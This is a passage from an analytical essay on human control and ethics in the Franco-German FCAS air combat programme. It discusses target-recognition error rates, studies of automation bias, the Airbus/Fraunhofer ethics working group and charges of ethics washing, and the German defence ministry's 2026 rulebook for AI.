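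The number is also useless unless the software's probabilities are right, and these are easy to misread. In an invented example, a drone surveys 2,000 vehicles, of which 100 are hostile. The recogniser detects 95% of the hostile vehicles and raises a false alarm on 5% of the harmless ones, so it flags 95 of each. An operator told that the system is "95% accurate" may think a flagged vehicle is almost certainly hostile, when the chance is one half. To reach Koch's 90% with this detector, engineers would have to cut the false alarm rate from 5% to about half of one percent.

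Koch's field offers a better solution, which is to add a second sensor. If it is just as good as the first and makes its mistakes *independently*, a vehicle that both flag is hostile 95% of the time. If the second report is a copy of the first, the chance is still 50%, but software that missed the duplication would display 95%. Lorries that look like hostile vehicles cause nearly as much error, because whatever fools one camera will probably fool the next. The threshold therefore depends on the data integrity checks, and an operator can't tell from the displayed probability alone whether they worked.

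The FCAS Forum's *FCAS AG Technical Responsibility Minutes of the meeting* (2023) record that members asked whether an AI has to understand a rule or only comply with it. Compliance is surely enough for a no-fly zone. Where a rule needs interpretation, a person has to understand it, and Koch's division of labour provides for that at first. He expects the system to take over more of the complex part as operators come to trust it. That worries me more for anything involving people than for no-fly zones, and it makes it rather important that operators judge the system's reliability accurately.

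### Locks, tests and outside audits

Koch also wants a lock that blocks all automated firing if anybody tampers with the controls, until someone releases the lock with a special key. This should ensure that the weapon in use is the one the authorities approved, so that nobody can blame an unauthorised change. But the lock does not protect against a bad setting that an authorised person has chosen, and Koch wants thresholds to be adjustable after approval. The lock could also trip by mistake and leave a ship undefended.

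Before a system enters service, Koch wants engineers to test it in simulation, on "digital twins" (software copies of the real system), and in live trials. Operators would train on it, and independent third parties, possibly certification authorities, would audit it. But testers can only try the situations they have thought of, and auditors need a standard to audit against. IEEE 7000 may not be suitable, because members at the 2023 meeting heard reasons why it might not fully apply to FCAS, according to the minutes.

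Azzano and colleagues used a different standard, the European Commission expert group's Assessment List for Trustworthy AI. They identified eight uses of AI in FCAS, from mission planning to maintenance, and applied the list to one of them, target recognition. They found about 90% of the questions on transparency and accountability "totally applicable", which means only that the questions were relevant to a combat aircraft, not that the aircraft met the requirements behind them.

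They announce the "full applicability" of the list in their summary, but they had tried only two of its seven parts. The parts they left for later include human oversight and technical robustness, probably the hardest for a weapon. They also recommended that the engineers responsible for target recognition carry out the assessment themselves, with help. This is a sensible way to improve a design, but it falls well short of the outside audit Koch asks for.

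The engineers could not sort the eight uses neatly into ethical and unethical ones, because the uses depend on each other. They warned that faster decisions might escalate a fight, and expected the separate functions to drift "almost inevitably" towards more autonomy. Their answer was to build meaningful human control into the main design points, but they hadn't yet defined that control.

### Do people catch the machine's mistakes?

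Most of these measures end with a person looking at a screen, so their success depends heavily on whether that person notices when the machine is wrong. Trusting the machine's advice too much, which psychologists call automation bias, can make its errors harder to notice.

The most relevant military evidence is fairly encouraging. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, compared 236 cadets at the US military academy at West Point with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. Participants had up to ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. They then received advice from an "AI" or a "human analyst" and could change their answer. In the easier rounds with AI advice, cadets switched to a wrong recommendation in 3.9% of all trials and the public in 9.0%. Counting only the trials in which the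 advice was wrong, the rates were about 8% and 18%.

Both groups failed to follow correct advice in about 44–45% of trials, although this measure doesn't distinguish distrust of the machine from confidence in one's first answer. Cadets changed their minds nearly twice as often when told the adviser had been extensively tested (8.5% against 4.6%), whether it was an AI or a person. Trained users should respond this way if the label is accurate, but the same response means a careless certificate could do a lot of damage.

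Training may explain the cadets' advantage, but the experiment can't prove it. The public took the test in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, and the cadets also did much better in the practice rounds, though the researchers adjusted for that. The experiment also didn't test whether people notice something the machine failed to flag, which is the weakness of a system in which only the AI designates targets.

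The evidence on explanations is worse for Koch. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) came close to testing his idea of showing which sensor decided the result. They asked 240 people to judge whether the prices of 16 used cars were reasonable, with advice from an AI that was right 75% of the time. Some participants saw only the AI's overall verdict. Others also saw a written explanation, separate verdicts based on the photographs and on the technical data, or all of these.

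People who saw the separate verdicts followed correct advice more often (74.7% of cases against 69.8%) but overrode wrong advice less often (35.8% against 41.9%). Written explanations also made people follow correct advice more often, but did not measurably help them catch errors. When the two verdicts agreed, participants took the agreement as proof. The display made no difference to what participants did when the verdicts conflicted, which is when Koch would want an operator to stop and think.

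Overall accuracy rose from 61.8% with the plain verdict to 66.9% with everything shown, but participants would have scored 75% by always accepting the AI's verdict. This matters to the case for human control because a person who checks a fairly good machine can make the results worse.

The experiment is a little unfair to information fusion. Mishra and colleagues chose the cars so that agreement between the two verdicts was no evidence of whether the AI was right, while agreement between independent sensors is normally good evidence. But with look-alike lorries, agreement might be as uninformative as it was in the experiment. Mishra and colleagues suggest showing the separate verdicts only when they conflict, and telling users what the conflict means for reliability. Koch could adopt both suggestions without changing anything else in his design.

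Explanations can also make people more confident without making them more accurate. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants got 37.0% of answers right alone and 49.8% after seeing the AI's answer. Explanations left accuracy about the same, at 48.8%, but raised confidence. In a targeting cell this could be harmful because a more confident operator has less reason to ask for another check.

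Koch's best defence is that soldiers have more expertise and motivation than study volunteers. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. All four that didn't find it tested experts on tasks that matched their work, and the three studies that found bias under those conditions found much weaker evidence of it. I find this defence plausible but limited, because an expert radiologist usually has more than ten seconds to decide and is not under fire.

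The demonstrator could help settle the matter. Air force operators could work through the same scenarios without AI, with AI, and with AI plus explanations, while the researchers planted false detections and left some real targets unmarked. The researchers would then publish how many of those mistakes the operators caught under realistic time pressure. If operators caught no more of them with the heatmaps and dialogues, the person who pressed "confirm" would be answerable for a decision that the design had not helped them make.

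## Whether industry-led ethics restrains weapons programmes or legitimizes them

Airbus paid for the Ethical AI Demonstrator, helped to found the FCAS working group, and stood to earn a great deal from FCAS. A sceptic may fairly ask whether the group was meant to restrain the programme or to make it easier to sell. Critics speak of "ethics washing" when ethical language or a committee wins acceptance for a project without changing what its engineers build.

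### How the working group began

German companies and researchers had been drawing up a national technology plan for FCAS since 2012. In January 2019, according to a timeline by Koch and Grohs, FKIE proposed "Ethically Aligned Engineering" as part of that plan, and Airbus proposed a joint working group. FKIE was not quite a neutral host, because by the same timeline it had informally represented the defence ministry in debates about armed drones since 2014.

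The group first met on 26 September 2019 in Bad Aibling, Bavaria. The agendas and attendance lists in FCAS Forum's *Responsible use of AI und a FCAS* (2023) include 21 attendees. Ten worked for Airbus, the defence and foreign ministries or the foreign intelligence service, and most of the others came from universities, research institutes and think tanks. The novelist Nora Bossong joined later. Janes (2020) reported that Airbus and FKIE presented the group to the public on 14 May 2020, when it had 17 experts, and that its founders expected it to last as long as FCAS.

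In its launch statement, Fraunhofer FKIE called the panel "independent" and said that members worked without pay and answered only to their consciences. The organisers, however, had ties to FCAS. Airbus was the programme's German prime contractor. Florian Keisinger, who ran the meetings with Koch, was in charge of Airbus's campaign for the aircraft, according to FCAS Forum's *Experts panel*. Fraunhofer FKIE's *Explainable AI* (2021) announced that Airbus had hired FKIE and a firm called DMI Solutions that year to build the demonstrator. FKIE had taken a contract from the company whose programme its own panel was examining. None of this was secret, and FKIE was an obvious choice for the work. Still, even independent members can discuss only what the organisers put on the agenda.

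The defence ministry, as the customer, also wanted people from different parts of society to accompany the technical development from an ethical and legal point of view. Ueberschär quotes a clause to this effect from the ministry's concept study for FCAS, which Airbus and Dassault were carrying out. The group apparently met that demand, which makes it look less like an Airbus publicity idea, but also less like a voluntary act of conscience.

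### The case for the working group

The best thing about the group was its timing. It met while the aircraft existed only on paper, and Thomas Grohs, Airbus's chief engineer for FCAS, attended every meeting for which it published a list of participants. Lawyers and theologians seldom get to talk to a chief engineer while he can still change nearly everything. Grohs told Aviation Today (2020) that he should not automate everything he could. He wanted "decisive break points" at which a person could step in on ethical grounds, and he wanted engineers to write these down as requirements for each functional chain (a sequence of steps the system carries out).

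The outside members' willingness to voice concerns suggests that the company did not invite them just for show. At the public launch, which FlightGlobal covered, Ueberschär called for clear "red lines". Frank Sauer, a political scientist at the German military university in Munich, said that handing kill decisions to a machine was unacceptable and warned that fighting at machine speed could mean escalating at machine speed.

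Participants in the FCAS Forum also criticised Airbus's work directly. According to the minutes of April 2021, one told the Airbus engineers that the European checklist they had applied to FCAS would suit Facebook just as well, and that nobody could derive "ethics by design" from it. Another objected to the plan for the demonstrator because a pilot would have three to five seconds to make a decision, not 30. The minutes don't name the speakers, so readers can't tell whether the second objection came from a pilot, which makes it slightly harder to weigh. Still, most arms projects don't publish criticism like this.

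Keisinger and Koch emphasised this openness in *Defence and responsibility*, writing that members did not have to align their views with the interests of the organisers or their own employers, and that the format depended on criticism. They planned two meetings a year and published results. They also acknowledged that social acceptance had "an important role to play".

### Ueberschär's three dilemmas

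The sharpest criticism came from a member, Ueberschär, who welcomed the group's creation in her essay for it and then set out three dilemmas it would face.

She asked whether it made sense to tie up billions in FCAS, which might become the "Berlin airport" of the Franco-German arms industry (the airport was notorious for its delays and costs), when climate change might threaten people's security more than any air force. But she also argued that democracies facing armed autocracies need credible forces, and that Germany owes Poland and Lithuania the means to guarantee their safety. She did not resolve this tension, and the group could hardly do so either, since its organisers had set it up to discuss how to use FCAS responsibly, not whether to build it.

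A second dilemma is between secrecy and publicity. To give useful advice, the group would need to know how engineers meant to program the system, which rules of engagement they assumed and what the weapons should be able to do. The state keeps such details secret, for what Ueberschär accepted were good reasons. Without these details, the group would stay vague and have little or no influence, and it could then become an "Ethikwaschmaschine" (ethics-washing machine) with little credibility. Members of parliament also had trouble getting information. In April 2026 the Green politician Jeanne Dillschneider complained that the defence ministry had answered her questions about FCAS inadequately (Table.Media, 2026).

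The third dilemma concerns democracy. Nobody elected the group, and its members can speak freely because they stand outside the political process. If they gained real influence over the programme, their right to it would be open to question, since those running the project answer to the government and parliament. Giving the group secret information and some power is the obvious remedy for ethics washing, but it would make the group's lack of a mandate a bigger problem. A parliamentary committee with security clearance and its own engineers would avoid both problems, but it would not be an industry initiative.

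Ueberschär also took a wider view of an engineer's duty than Koch does. She recalled the German nuclear physicists who publicly opposed nuclear armament in the Göttingen Declaration of 1957 and accepted harsh criticism from the chancellor, Konrad Adenauer, for doing so. In her view, responsibility can require experts to speak out against work in their own field. Koch leaves little room for this because he takes the decision to build a weapon as given.

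### Criticism from outside

The most detailed outside criticism comes from the Informationsstelle Militarisierung, an anti-militarist research group in Tübingen. In *Luftkampfsystem FCAS*, Marischka (2023) thought the working group's members seriously wanted to keep people involved in decisions to kill and to guarantee this through the design. He doubted they would succeed, because France and Spain had no reason to accept a design that might lose fights and export orders to less scrupulous competitors.

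He also objected that the group had said little about AI in electronic warfare, where software jams, hides and imitates signals. He considered this a serious gap for an aircraft that France also wanted to carry nuclear weapons. He found no sign in the documents he saw that the demonstrator would estimate civilian casualties. He accused leading members of working towards a very broad definition of human control and a narrow definition of autonomous weapons, and of dismissing the term "autonomous weapons systems" as a "deliberately misleading" slogan. He expected this to harm the international effort to regulate such weapons.

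The defence ministry now counts a system as a lethal autonomous weapon only if its main purpose is to use deadly force solely against people and it perceives, decides and learns without any human influence. Almost nothing an air force might buy would meet that definition. A drone that hunted vehicles by itself would fall outside it, even if there were people in the vehicles. The ministry agreed the wording with the foreign office, and there is no evidence that the working group contributed to it, but Marischka was right to worry about where the argument over terms was heading.

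Other opponents of FCAS had no particular objection to the working group. In the talk *Zur Aktualität und Brüchigkeit von FCAS*, the peace campaigner Henken (2021) attacked the programme for its cost, which he put at about €150 billion for Germany alone, and for feeding an arms race, but didn't mention the group. If he is right, even an honest ethics panel would have been advising on a project that should not exist. Scholars have written a good deal about military AI in general, including Weber's objections, but seem to have published little about this group.

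### "Politically and socially enforceable"

Koch has written that without a visible analysis of controllability and accountability, projects such as FCAS would hardly be "politically and socially enforceable". "Enforceable" is probably a literal translation of the German *durchsetzbar*, which describes something that can be pushed through against resistance. Critics will read this as an admission that the ethics work is meant to overcome voters' opposition to the aircraft. Bruno Fichefeux, Airbus's head of FCAS, came close to saying so on the group's website, where he said he was convinced that "to successfully implement" such a project, one had to involve people from society, particularly critical ones.

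A more charitable reading is that a democracy should not buy weapons its citizens reject, and that citizens can't judge a weapon without seeing how anyone would control it. This is a good principle, but it requires that the analysis could have gone against the project and that an unfavourable finding would have had consequences.

The group had ruled out part of that possibility early on. In the FCAS Forum's *Ethics of defence*, a joint article from November 2020, the group wrote that the key question was not whether FCAS would use automation, since without a high level of automation the system would be "ineffective, and thus pointless". It also called the debate a "critical self-affirmation of European strength". Ueberschär and Sauer are both listed as members under the article. The group could still have refused something narrower, such as automatic attacks on people, but it doesn't seem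 to have published a joint refusal of any kind.

Koch therefore concedes a motive that Airbus plainly had. This does not prove ethics washing, because a company that needs public consent has a good reason to make real concessions. Much depends on who can withhold that consent. Members of the group could only refuse to lend their names, whereas the Bundestag could refuse funding. Henken said in 2021 that the manufacturers were pressing for one large framework contract to avoid smaller contracts that parliament would have had to approve one by one. If so, industry was inviting debate about ethics while trying to reduce the number of parliamentary votes.

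### What the working group changed

FKIE's launch statement gave the group the task to "define and propose" guard rails for FCAS. It could not veto anything.

The group's clearest effect was on the demonstrator, which was only a simulation. At a meeting in April 2021, the group decided to have it built, and someone pointed out that conditions in a real operation change within seconds and suggested that the scenario should change too. By October 2022, probably because of this criticism, the slides described a "Dynamic Scenario" with enemy batteries and ground troops on the move.

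No FCAS requirement, supply contract or aircraft design is publicly known to have changed because of the group. Much of the programme was secret, so the group may have had effects that outsiders couldn't see, but the organisers' own account is not encouraging. By March 2023 Koch and Grohs listed seven meetings, a book, several NATO events and an appearance at an international summit in The Hague. In their last entry, they looked ahead to a new technology roadmap in July 2023 and asked whether it would put the group's insights into practice. They don't seem to have published an answer. Nor have engineers published the break points that Grohs wanted for each functional chain.

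The group also remained almost entirely German. Its founders had promised to bring in the partner nations, and a Spanish colonel came in October 2021, but the attendance lists include no French official and nobody from Dassault. At the launch, Grohs said that engineers should build the neural networks in modules, since their behaviour might differ between users "according to their ethical understanding". This is practical in a multinational project, but it lets each country choose its own moral limits, so Germany could have insisted on a break point that another air force left out of the same aircraft.

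In July 2026 the group's website still gave 31 March 2023 as the date of its latest meeting, and it is unclear what has become of the group since France and Germany dropped the joint fighter. It would still have work to do, because it mostly discussed networking and AI. According to junge Welt, the German government wants to continue the networked "system of systems", and Archambault (2026), in *The Restructuring of FCAS*, found genuine progress in several parts of the programme outside the fighter.

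There is also little evidence that it legitimized FCAS. Nobody seems to have measured whether it changed anyone's mind about the programme, and it didn't win over the peace movement. The strongest criticism the evidence supports is that Airbus gained a respectable forum while giving up little of its freedom to design what it liked.

### A white paper and a binding rulebook

A later project had fewer safeguards against presenting itself too favourably. In March 2025 another Fraunhofer institute, IOSB, and the sensor manufacturer HENSOLDT published a joint white paper on AI in military reconnaissance. The press release, Fraunhofer IOSB's *Whitepaper zur ethischen Verantwortung beim Einsatz von KI in der militärischen Aufklärung* (2025), describes three uses: classifying ships, protecting military camps and assessing threats in cities. It says that responsible use is possible if people consistently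 respect ethical principles, which is close to a tautology. It adds that transparent decisions, clear controls and explainable AI guarantee human control at all times. Koch's own examples show why nobody should promise that. The release mentions no outside critics, and by comparison the minutes of the FCAS working group contain a welcome amount of disagreement.

The German defence ministry (BMVg) can enforce rules on suppliers in a way no panel can, because it decides what the armed forces buy and use. BMVg's *Künstliche Intelligenz* (2026), its rulebook for AI, took effect on 9 April. Developers must keep test data separate from training data, and qualified people who did not directly work on a system's development must validate it, and do so again after any retraining. The ministry wants these measures in contracts and acceptance procedures as a binding minimum, subject to independent checks.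 No AI system may enter service until it has passed a conformity check and received a permit, and weapons need a separate legal review. A supplier that ignores these rules may be unable to deliver its product, a penalty the FCAS working group could not impose.

The ministry's position on human control is now close to Koch's. It distinguishes control from interaction and says that a person need not interact with a weapon every time it is used. Less interaction may be enough in air combat or at sea, far from civilians, than in a city. People must still set the mission's aim, target types, duration and area, and take responsibility for the decision to use the weapon and for any violations of the law. The ministry also requires ethical checks on systems that outside companies design, so that responsibility remains clear between supplier and soldier. There is no sign that any of this came from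 the working group. The ministry took its ethical principles from NATO and its account of human control from a position it shares with France.

The ministry's binding rules are partly permissive. Their stated aim is to enable the responsible use of AI without substantially restricting or delaying it, and they treat bans as a last resort. The ministry wants officials to weigh the risks of *not* using AI and to consider how moral preferences shift during crisis and conflict. It also buys and uses the AI that its rules govern, so it has interests of its own.

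The ministry's requirement that every decision have a clearly named "responsible person or system component" would surely trouble Koch, who has argued for years that a component can't be responsible for anything.
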